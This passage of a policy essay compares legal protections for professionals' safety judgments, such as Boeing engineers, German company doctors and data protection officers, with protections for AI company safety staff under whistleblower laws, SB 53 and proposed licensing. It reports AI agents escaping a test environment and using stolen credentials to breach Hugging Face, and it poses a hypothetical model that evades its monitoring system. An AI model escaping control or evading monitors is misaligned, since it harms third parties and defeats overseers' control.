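A 2022 dispute shows both the strength and the main weakness of the Boeing arrangement. According to SPEEA (2024), the engineers' union, two unit members insisted that Boeing redo an analysis of the onboard computer networks on its 777 and 787 aircraft to follow new FAA guidance. Managers objected to the cost and delay. After almost six months, the engineers won with the FAA's support, and Boeing redid the analysis.

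Both engineers then received identical negative performance reviews. Boeing uses performance reviews to decide on raises, promotions and layoffs. The union alleges that their manager admitted giving the low ratings at the request of the 777 and 787 managers. One engineer left. The other filed a complaint, and Boeing told him that the facts did not meet the legal threshold for interference or the definition of retaliation. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Boeing said its investigators had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of interference or retaliation.

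The union's account is not neutral, because the union was in a dispute with Boeing and wanted a copy of the company's report to the FAA. If the account is accurate, the law protected the engineers' decision much better than it protected the engineers themselves. They could refuse an approval that Boeing needed, and they had a regulator to back them. But an engineer who later faced the same choice would know what had happened to their performance reviews, and might be less willing to refuse.

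An FAA expert panel ordered by Congress reached a similar conclusion in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. Boeing had moved its certifying unit's administration away from the design engineers and business units in 2021, and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022. The panel agreed that these changes had reduced the opportunities for interference, but found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. A member's ordinary company supervisor still took part in the annual audit of the member's work for the FAA, and some engineers had a new supervisor on paper but kept reporting to the old one.

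FAA staff also told the panel about cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled a unit member's decision, without consulting the member or the FAA team that oversees Boeing. A rule that bars only the employer from interfering would not prevent the regulator from undercutting its own representatives in this way.

### Company doctors and safety engineers in Germany

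Germany's 1973 occupational safety act, the Arbeitssicherheitsgesetz, requires employers to appoint company doctors and safety engineers to advise on dangers at work. Section 8 frees them from instructions when they apply their professional knowledge, and forbids the employer to disadvantage them for doing their job. Oregon's judges, by contrast, were willing in 1947 to leave company doctors to their employers.

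The guarantee protects their conclusions, but the employer can still reject them. If a safety engineer concludes that a press needs a guard, the plant manager can refuse to buy one. The engineer may then take the proposal to the company's top management. If management also refuses, it has to give its reasons in writing and send a copy to the works council, the body that employees elect to represent them. If the press later injures someone, investigators can use the written refusal to establish who knew about the danger, so a manager may think harder before refusing in writing than in a private conversation.

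An employer that has a works council also needs the council's consent to appoint or remove an employed company doctor or safety engineer. In 1988 the Federal Labour Court held that an employer could not avoid this requirement by dismissing a company doctor for reasons related to the medical role. Workers have a good reason to defend an honest expert, because a bad safety judgment would hurt them. Residents near a chemical plant and customers who buy its products have no seat on the council.

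The protection is weaker when an employer hires a freelance doctor or an outside service, as the act allows. The works council then has a right to give its opinion but no veto, and the employer can let the contract expire. Good evidence is hard to find on whether section 8 changes the advice experts give. German workplaces have become much safer since 1973, but so have workplaces in countries without such a rule.

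### Data protection officers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires public bodies and many companies to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors how the organisation handles personal data. Under Article 38(3), the organisation must not give the officer instructions about these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest management level.

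The employer chooses the officer, and no regulator has to approve the choice. The officer can advise against a new use of customers' data but can't prohibit it. But the officer works with the regulator, which can prohibit it, so managers have some reason to listen.

The GDPR allows fines for breaking this rule of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company of Boeing's size, 2% would be about $1.3 billion, although actual fines have been far smaller. In 2022 Berlin's regulator announced a fine of €525,000 against a retail company whose data protection officer also managed two firms that processed data for it, and so was checking his own decisions. Conflicting duties are easier to prove than pressure on the officer, as is also the case under the American aviation law.

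European regulators surveyed organisations and their data protection officers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they received no instructions on how to do their work, though some lacked time and resources. This is encouraging, but officers who fear their employer may not admit it in a questionnaire, and an employer who picks an officer likely to go along with its wishes doesn't need to give instructions.

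Germany is stricter than the GDPR. An employer there needs a serious reason to dismiss a mandatory data protection officer, even when the dismissal has nothing to do with data protection. The engineering company Leistritz dismissed its officer in 2018, saying that it was outsourcing the work as part of a reorganisation. German courts did not consider that a serious enough reason. In 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany may keep the stricter rule, as long as an employer can still remove an officer who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the job properly.

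The German rule avoids the dispute over motives that makes California's protection for doctors hard to use. The officer doesn't have to prove why the employer acted, because the employer has to show a serious reason. However, a company may have to keep an officer it no longer needs. It could still hold back a raise, and the officer would have to prove the motive to challenge that.

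## What protects the safety judgments of AI company staff today?

Most engineers at American AI companies are employees at will, as Grace Pierce was, so their employer can dismiss them unless a contract or a specific law forbids it. This is the default rule in every state except Montana. A manager in California who thinks an engineer is too cautious about releasing a model can usually dismiss the engineer for that reason alone.

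California courts recognise an exception for dismissals that violate public policy, similar to the one New Jersey's judges created in *Pierce*. In 1998 the state's supreme court let Richard Green, a quality inspector at an aircraft parts maker, sue over his dismissal, which he said followed his complaints about parts that had failed inspection. He could rely on public policy because federal regulations already covered the safety of aircraft parts. An AI engineer dismissed after raising a safety concern would also have to find an existing rule that covers it.

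California's general whistleblower statute has the same limit. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, or who refuse to take part in one. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's is an exception.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

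In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that whistleblower laws did not help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that the signatories wanted companies to let researchers raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation.

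One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI without signing a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That July, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024), OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive.

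A ban on retaliatory dismissal would not have helped Kokotajlo, because he had already left his job. He needed a law that voided the agreement, as Oregon law now does for some agreements that silence doctors.

### California's Senate Bill 53

California's law on the most powerful AI models, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its employee protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by a developer losing control of its model. An engineer who helps build a model and notices a danger may not qualify.

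The law protects two kinds of report. In the first, an employee reports that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be of a listed type, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

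Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. A model that seemed likely to injure 40 people would not meet it. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users in separate conversations probably wouldn't either, because there would be no single incident.

Their criticism leaves out the other kind of report that Senate Bill 53 protects, which is a report that the company has broken the law's own rules. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. A researcher who finds that managers skipped a test promised in the framework can report that without estimating how many people might die. This protection will probably be more useful in practice, but the company writes the framework and can avoid violations by promising less.

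The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

An employee punished for making a report can sue, ask for an injunction while the case continues and recover legal fees if they win. The burden of proof favours the employee, who has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A California doctor, by contrast, must show that advocacy for patients was the main reason for the dismissal.

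Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Earlier versions had covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. Leaving them out is hard to justify, since a contractor who tests a model for dangerous abilities may learn as much about it as an employee, and is usually easier to dismiss. "Illusion" overstates the problem, though, because the law's burden-of-proof rule alone gives a safety researcher who qualifies a real advantage in court.

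### Federal proposals and European rules

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, so judges would not have to define it from scratch. The bill would also stop companies from requiring staff to agree in advance to arbitration, which usually keeps disputes out of public view.

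In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues report that this version covers contractors as well as employees. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions.

All of these were still proposals in late August 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the next month. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, and negotiators can drop amendments in the final talks.

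From August 2, 2026, the AI Act extends the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It explicitly forbids reprisals such as negative performance reviews and transfers of duties, the kind of punishment that two Boeing engineers said they received after winning a dispute over an analysis. If someone is penalized after making a protected report, the employer has to prove that the penalty was unrelated to the report.

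| | Senate Bill 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Proposed, and not law in August 2026 | Applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Who is protected | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | AI employees, and contractors too in the defence bill version | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff |
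| What they can report | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own rules | Substantial and specific danger, or lawbreaking | Breaches of EU law |

The European directive covers only breaches of law, but these can include ignoring a serious risk, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks. Its coverage is therefore closer to the federal proposal's than the breach requirement suggests. The bigger limitation for American companies is that the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher employed in San Francisco would have difficulty relying on it.

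### Reporting a danger is not the same as deciding

A safety engineer might conclude that a new model needs another four weeks of testing because it sometimes evades its monitoring system, while her manager wants to release it on Monday. If she writes a report, Senate Bill 53 protects it.

A manager can read an employee's safety report, disagree with it and release the model anyway. He can also ask another team to repeat the test and accept that team's result if he prefers it. Neither action breaks the whistleblower provisions as long as he does not punish her for reporting. If he gives the next evaluation to someone else, the employee may have a claim, but only if she can show that her report contributed to the change. She could complain again if the release violated the company's published framework, but she could not stop the release herself.

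A Boeing engineer who acts for the aviation regulator can withhold an approval that the aircraft needs. None of these whistleblower rules gives an AI engineer that power.

OpenAI has overridden employees' concerns in this way at least twice, according to press reports. Its leaders released GPT-4 Omni in May 2024 despite employees' worries about the schedule, and sped through safety testing, according to a Washington Post investigation that Press Herald describes. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

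In the other case, two employees warned OpenAI executives before a serious breach. They said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cited The New York Times.

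In October OpenAI announced that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the two employees were worried about the right thing, although the monitoring available months earlier may not have worked as well. An anti-retaliation rule could have protected their jobs, but the executives could still have rejected the warning.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

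Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine the breach independently. Wang was a programme manager and, according to the three researchers' letter, coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

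OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for a breach of trust after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

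The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Each also describes a different explanation from the company:

- Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and he points out that talking to METR was his job.
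- Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property.
- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the four-page letter that the three dismissed employees published on October 8. They denied leaking concerns to a news site about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model, and feared that the company might use their dismissal to limit outside auditors' access. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

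Later reports added a possible reason for the company's suspicion. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had worked with METR on the investigation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs. A security team could reasonably ask about disappearing messages, but they are also an ordinary privacy setting and don't show what anyone wrote.

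The facts that would settle the dispute are not public. OpenAI has not published the messages, named the policies it relied on or identified any confidential information that the researchers shared. It is also unclear whether the company has dismissed other staff for similar conduct. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

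### What the law could do for them

If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals were probably lawful. An employer can dismiss an at-will employee for breaking its rules on confidential information, and Senate Bill 53 does not protect reading an executive's email. If one of the three had also made a protected report, the researcher would first have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI could then probably win with clear evidence of a serious leak.

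The researchers' own account doesn't guarantee them a remedy either. Suppose OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for being too open with METR. METR is not a government authority, his manager or a colleague, so what he told it would probably not count as a protected report under Senate Bill 53. The federal proposal as introduced has a similar gap, because it protects only reports to the government and within the company. OpenAI's promise to work with outside evaluators was voluntary, so a court might not treat it as the kind of public policy that Richard Green could rely on.

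They would have a better case if they had warned managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the company's safety framework before the dismissals. Korbak and Balesni probably had jobs that qualify, but it is less certain that Wang did. In the Hugging Face breach, AI agents escaped control and attacked another company, and Senate Bill 53 lists both types of incident. The reported harm fell far short of $1 billion, but a researcher could have argued that a more capable model with the same weak monitoring might do much more damage.

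Their public letter can't serve as that warning, because they wrote it after losing their jobs. Their public statements focus on contact with outside groups and don't identify an internal report as the cause. An earlier report may exist in OpenAI's files. The researchers could demand those files and the evidence from the investigation in a lawsuit, unless their contracts require private arbitration.

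## Would licensing give AI engineers the power to refuse?

Whistleblower laws protect an AI engineer who reports a danger, but they don't let the engineer stop a release. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants engineers to be able to refuse reckless orders. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she proposes that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a licence, as doctors do, and risk losing it for careless work. Engineers could then respond that carrying out such an order would be malpractice.

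### What the licence would involve

Congress would create a federal licensing board of engineers and members of the public. The board would set the qualifications for a licence and decide which jobs count as AI engineering. It and professional associations would write technical and ethical standards far more detailed than today's voluntary codes. Sharma models these standards on the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to produce.

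Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. Penalties would range from extra training to loss of the licence. Injured people could also sue the engineer for malpractice, and the jury would have to apply the profession's standard of sensible practice, not its own.

Sharma also wants the person who gives an AI product its final approval to be responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the safety tests. The American Society of Civil Engineers applied a similar rule after a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part of the work, but the society's conduct committee held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it.

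The licence would cover commercial products but not research, which Sharma compares to doctors studying new treatments in a laboratory. That could leave out some important safety judgments. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers escaped from a test environment, and an engineer who wanted to stop such a test might not be doing licensed work. Sharma also leaves the board to decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. If the board decided that it doesn't, many safety researchers would have no licence to rely on.

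### Could an employer still overrule a licensed engineer?

Sharma argues that a hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients in a day if care would suffer, because the doctor would be committing malpractice. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) similarly argues that a hospital can't cut its budget if the cut would force doctors to compromise care.

After private equity firms bought the hospitals in one study, the hospitals cut spending on emergency department salaries, and deaths there rose, although the doctors had licences. The study doesn't show that any of the hospitals committed malpractice. This is part of the problem with the comparison, because a malpractice claim requires an injured patient who can prove that a particular doctor was careless. A hospital can understaff its shifts for years without causing an injury that anyone can trace to the staffing.

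Malpractice law also bars doctors from certain acts without forbidding hospitals to ask for them. Illinois, Texas and California passed laws to protect doctors who already had licences from interference or retaliation, which would hardly have been necessary if the threat of malpractice suits were enough protection. Sharma could reply that hospitals with employed doctors do about as well as others on most measures of quality, so perhaps many doctors do resist unsafe demands. But employers may make few such demands, and the studies can't distinguish the two explanations.

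Second, she expects AI companies to pay for their engineers' malpractice cover, as hospitals do, and therefore to avoid putting them in risky situations. Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, expects professional status to affect insurance differently. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), his essay summarised in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*, compares two ways of treating AI developers. If they are ordinary employees, their employer shares liability for their negligence and has strong reasons to buy insurance and defend them in court. If they are professionals, each would probably need an individual or group policy.

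Companies that compete for scarce engineers might well pay the premiums anyway. But a company could decide that a higher premium costs less than a late release.

Sharma's third argument is that an engineer could leave a big company and use their licence to reassure investors and customers of a new one. This would help someone who builds medical software more than someone who works on the largest models, since Sharma points out that the cost of training keeps most start-ups from challenging the big companies. Engineers can already change jobs without a licence, and a disciplinary record under a licensing system would follow them to the next employer.

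Mandatory standards would help engineers more than any of this, because engineers could cite a specific rule when they refuse. Grace Pierce lost her case against Ortho Pharmaceutical because she could not point to such a rule, while Richard Green could cite federal regulations on aircraft parts. If an engineer were dismissed for refusing to break a binding AI standard, the case would be much more like Green's.

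The standards could also protect engineers' contact with outsiders. Sharma wants the standards to require companies to share information about serious risks, just as the American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge for personal gain. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with an outside evaluator, would have had a stronger answer if a professional rule had required him to share what he knew.

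### Which parts of AI work need professional judgment?

The malpractice standard gives professionals unusual deference, and Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, examines whether AI work qualifies for it. He thinks an occupation should meet three conditions:

- Its practitioners must use considerable judgment, because the science is uncertain.
- Serious harm is sometimes unavoidable even when they work competently.
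- Society depends on the service.

He argues that a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient. Courts first applied the standard to doctors and lawyers when professional education was still poorly developed.

Choi tests the first condition by examining the work of building a neural network, a type of AI model that learns patterns from large amounts of data.

| Part of the work | What calls for judgment | What experts could agree on |
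|---|---|---|
| Designing the model and its training | Choosing the network's structure, learning algorithm and settings | The range of settings that usually works |
| Preparing the data | Deciding how to label, clean and expand the data | Standard labels and certified datasets |
| Testing | Deciding whether the test data represent the real world | Numerical measures of performance |

The settings, called hyperparameters, leave the most room for discretion. One controls how much the model changes after each round of training. A model that learns too little from its examples can't do the task, and one that fits them too closely fails on new ones. No theory predicts the best settings in advance, so engineers rely on experience and trial and error. A jury would have trouble saying which of two competent engineers had made the careless choice. But Choi thinks the range of sensible choices is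 fairly narrow, and software can increasingly find good settings automatically.

Data work is more routine. To train a model to distinguish cats from dogs, someone has to label thousands of pictures. People who invent their own labels use them inconsistently. ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images, avoids this by using an existing set of labels. Engineers need more skill when they have too little data and create extra examples, for instance by rotating pictures, because doing this badly can introduce errors.

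Choi is most hopeful about agreed standards for testing. Engineers usually keep back 20% to 50% of their data, train the model on the rest and measure how often it is right about the examples they kept back. A profession could easily forbid testing a model on the same examples it learned from. Conventional software is harder to test, because a program can fail at any point and a sample of tests reveals little about how it will behave in untested cases.

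Choi therefore considers the first condition only partly met. The second is easier to satisfy, because a model only approximates the real world and even a competently built one will sometimes cause harm. The third is the main obstacle, because in 2024 he thought society did not yet depend on AI services. He compared them to early aviation, when the law imposed strict liability, so operators had to pay for crash damage even if no one had been careless. He favours the same approach for AI until it becomes essential. After that, courts could apply the malpractice standard to discretionary work and ordinary negligence to work where experts agree. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, also preferred strict liability for the near term.

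Choi's third condition is now the most outdated, since far more people and businesses use AI than in 2024. His optimism about testing also fits some tasks better than others. Counting how many cats a model labels correctly is easy, but establishing whether a model would evade its monitoring system after release is much harder. Choi acknowledges that novel outputs are difficult to check and that models can behave strangely under deliberate attack. Safety judgments may therefore need more professional discretion than most AI work, which strengthens the case for treating the people who make them as professionals.

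Strict liability would give a company a financial reason to listen to a worried engineer, but would not give the engineer a right to refuse. Sharma objects to Choi's caution for a different reason. She regards the lack of agreed standards as a reason to create a profession, because licensing would force engineers to develop them.

### The Texas software licence

In June 1998 the Texas engineering board made software engineering a licensed discipline, hoping to improve both education and practice. According to Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, the society's council declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not solve the problem of unreliable software. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with another computing society because the committee had become too closely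 associated with licensing.

An ACM task force on safety-critical software unanimously rejected licensing under the existing engineering system. Its chairs explained why in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM, and some of their reasons were practical. Candidates for an engineering licence had to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers need. The exams were multiple-choice and typically took three years to update, which was too long for a field that changed so quickly.

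More seriously, the industrial exemption would have excused almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software. The task force also warned about lawsuits. Courts had refused to recognise malpractice by software engineers, partly because the engineers had no licence. This supports Sharma's prediction that courts won't apply the professional standard without one. Licensed engineers would probably need insurance, and premiums in some professions reached $50,000 a year. Over time, juries and insurers might have more influence than engineers over what counted as good practice.

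Supporters also had a reasonable argument. An article in Communications of the ACM argued that every field needs to mature and that licensing has a good record of helping them do so.

Neither side's predictions came true in Texas. Two Rice University professors, sceptical from the start, looked back after four years in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (Communications of the ACM). They concluded that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative", and no student had asked them about it.

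A national exam for software engineers, introduced in 2013 by NCEES, the council that runs engineering licence exams, did little better. Only 81 candidates took it in five annual sittings, and the council dropped it after April 2019. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), an article from the National Society of Professional Engineers. An NCEES official said it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the field.

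We can learn little from this history about a licence that engineers would need in order to work, because most software engineers never needed this one. But it does show how lawmakers could make Sharma's plan ineffective. AI companies could ask Congress for their own industrial exemption, and if Congress agreed, the law would cover independent consultants but not the staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

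### Objections to licensing AI engineers

#### Standards

Critics say AI is too new to have a standard practice. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* similarly says that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because the standard of care is hard to define. Sharma replies that medicine and law are also partly arts, and that a profession can ban the worst practices before it agrees on the best ones.

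She has good evidence that such practices exist. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. One review that she cites covered 731 of these models and found that only five had performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. Another examined 62 and found none fit for clinical use. Both reviews found basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested the tools. A licensing board could punish errors like these now, but it would find it much harder to say how many weeks of safety testing a new general-purpose model needs.

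#### Restricted entry

In an interview with Fordham, Sharma said the biggest criticism of her plan is that professionals who control a licensing board can keep newcomers out and charge more. The medical profession's history suggests that this can happen. Cosmetologists on average need ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, which is hard to explain as a safety measure.

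Sharma would give non-practising members half the seats on the board and have the Federal Trade Commission watch for anticompetitive rules. That is sensible, and it would also help with a problem specific to AI. So many leading engineers work for a handful of companies that a board of practising engineers could easily end up representing their employers. But the board would also need money to be independent, and Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards are short of staff and funds and don't enforce their standards well.

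#### Blame

A licence could make it easier for a company to blame an engineer for a decision that managers had effectively made. The rule that one person is responsible for the whole product increases this risk, because the engineer who signs off may have had too little time to check everyone else's work.

Sharma replies that the malpractice standard protects careful engineers from juries who judge with hindsight, and that courts already know how to divide responsibility within large teams. The first point is persuasive for an engineer who followed accepted practice and was unlucky, but the standard is less help to one who signed because a manager had refused to delay the release.

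#### Work moving abroad

In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) saw the appeal of Sharma's plan but doubted it was feasible. Commenters on the post pointed out that companies could build models in countries that don't require a licence, and that anyone could download a model made elsewhere.

When critics say that licensing would chill innovation, Sharma answers that research could continue and that she doesn't mind if fewer products reach the market. Her answer doesn't settle the problem of foreign competition. Congress could require a licensed engineer to approve any AI product sold in the United States, wherever it was built. This requirement would work reasonably well for companies that want American customers, but it wouldn't cover models that people download for free.

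#### Political interest

A witness mentioned Sharma's plan at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2024. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) describes a more recent New York bill that would bar companies from offering chatbots that give substantive advice if a person would need a professional licence to give it, and would let people sue companies that broke the rule. The bill resembles the corporate practice doctrine more closely than Sharma's plan does, because it restricts an unlicensed company that provides a professional service. It would not require the engineers who build a chatbot to have a licence, or protect them if they objected to its release.

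### A licensed engineer who wants four more weeks

Suppose the safety engineer who wanted four more weeks of testing has a licence, and so do her colleagues. Her manager still wants to release the model on Monday.

If a binding standard requires the tests she wants to run, she can refuse to approve the release. Any licensed colleague the manager asks next must refuse too or risk the same penalty. But the refusals would stop the release only if the law also barred the company from releasing a model without a licensed engineer's approval.

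If the standard leaves the amount of testing to professional judgment, the manager can look for a colleague who thinks the model is ready, as the management company did when it replaced Dr Lee with Dr Shaw. The malpractice standard allows minority views as long as responsible experts support them. Sharma considers this an advantage because it lets engineers disagree without fear of being sued, but it would also protect the colleague who approved Monday's release.

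The manager could also accept the engineer's refusal and then give her a poor performance review, as two Boeing engineers say happened to them. A board that licenses only engineers could not discipline a manager without a licence.

A licence alone would help an engineer refuse mainly when the standard is so clear that no competent engineer could approve the release. In less certain cases, she would also need a rule that stops her employer from punishing her or replacing her with someone more willing to approve it. Otherwise she could be fired for refusing to approve an unsafe model, even though she could lose her licence for approving it.

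## Which parts of the medical rule could carry over to AI companies?

Where the medical rule works, it relies on several features of medical practice that AI companies mostly lack. No court appears to have applied the doctrine to an AI company, so any comparison is largely inferred from the medical laws.

### Five conditions

| Condition | Medicine | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A licence without which the act is illegal | Every state requires one | None exists |
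| An identifiable patient | Almost always | Rarely, because the harm may fall on strangers |
| A decision one person makes | Often, such as ordering a scan | Seldom, because teams test and executives decide |
| An accepted standard of care | Yes, with room for disagreement | Mostly the companies' own frameworks |
| A way to practise outside a large company | Yes, though fewer doctors do | Very limited for the largest models |

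The lack of a licence matters most for an ownership rule, because the licensing argument requires one. The other two kinds of rule don't need a licence, because a statute can protect people based on their jobs, as California's Senate Bill 53 does.

A doctor owes loyalty to a specific person, the patient. OpenAI has a rough substitute in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the terms on which the state let the company restructure. On safety and security issues, the board of OpenAI's commercial company may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. This resembles a doctor's duty to put the patient first. But humanity can't complain to a medical board or sue as a patient can, and it is hard to tell when a company has neglected such a broad mission.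 Experts argue in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Anthropic similarly has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

Few safety decisions at AI companies are made by one person. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release it. Choi adds that engineers often reuse or rely on other people's choices. A law could still protect something narrower than the release decision, such as the written finding of the person responsible for a particular test.

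AI systems also do part of the work. Good figures on their share are hard to find, but Anthropic gave an indication in February 2026. It judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

The nearest thing to a standard of care is the safety framework each large company writes for itself. Anthropic published eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026, and described some of the assessments it required as "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI has two frameworks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the older one includes outside testing, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI wrote the newer one to comply with Senate Bill 53, so an engineer who refused to skip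 an outside test might have no legal rule to cite.

A doctor who falls out with a hospital can open a practice, at some expense, but an engineer who leaves an AI company can't do the same with a frontier model. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its share sale revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. This figure gives an idea of what a competitor would need, though it isn't the price of training one model. The engineer could join an outside evaluator, but the evaluator would still need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model. An engineer who loses the job therefore usually loses access to the system they were worried about.

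### An engineer's finding and three ways past it

In this invented case, a company's published framework bars the release of any model that evades its monitoring system in more than 1% of test runs. An engineer, Ms Park, runs 400 tests and finds 12 evasions, or 3%. She writes that the results do not support release. Her manager wants to release the model on Monday and considers three options:

- raising the limit from 1% to 5%
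- moving Ms Park to another project and giving the evaluation to someone else
- asking her colleague Mr Cole to sign instead

Mr Cole thinks nine of the evasions were harmless faults in the test, and he may be right. Excluding them would leave three in 400, or 0.75%, and the model would pass.

| Manager's move | Ownership rule | Non-interference rule | Anti-retaliation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the limit | Allowed | Forbidden for a model that has already been through testing | Allowed |
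| Reassigns Ms Park | Allowed | Forbidden if the aim is to change the finding | Forbidden if it punishes a protected report |
| Asks Mr Cole to sign | Allowed | Depends on who may choose the assessor | Allowed |

No state or country has enacted the first two rules for AI safety staff, so those columns show what such rules could plausibly say.

#### The ownership rule

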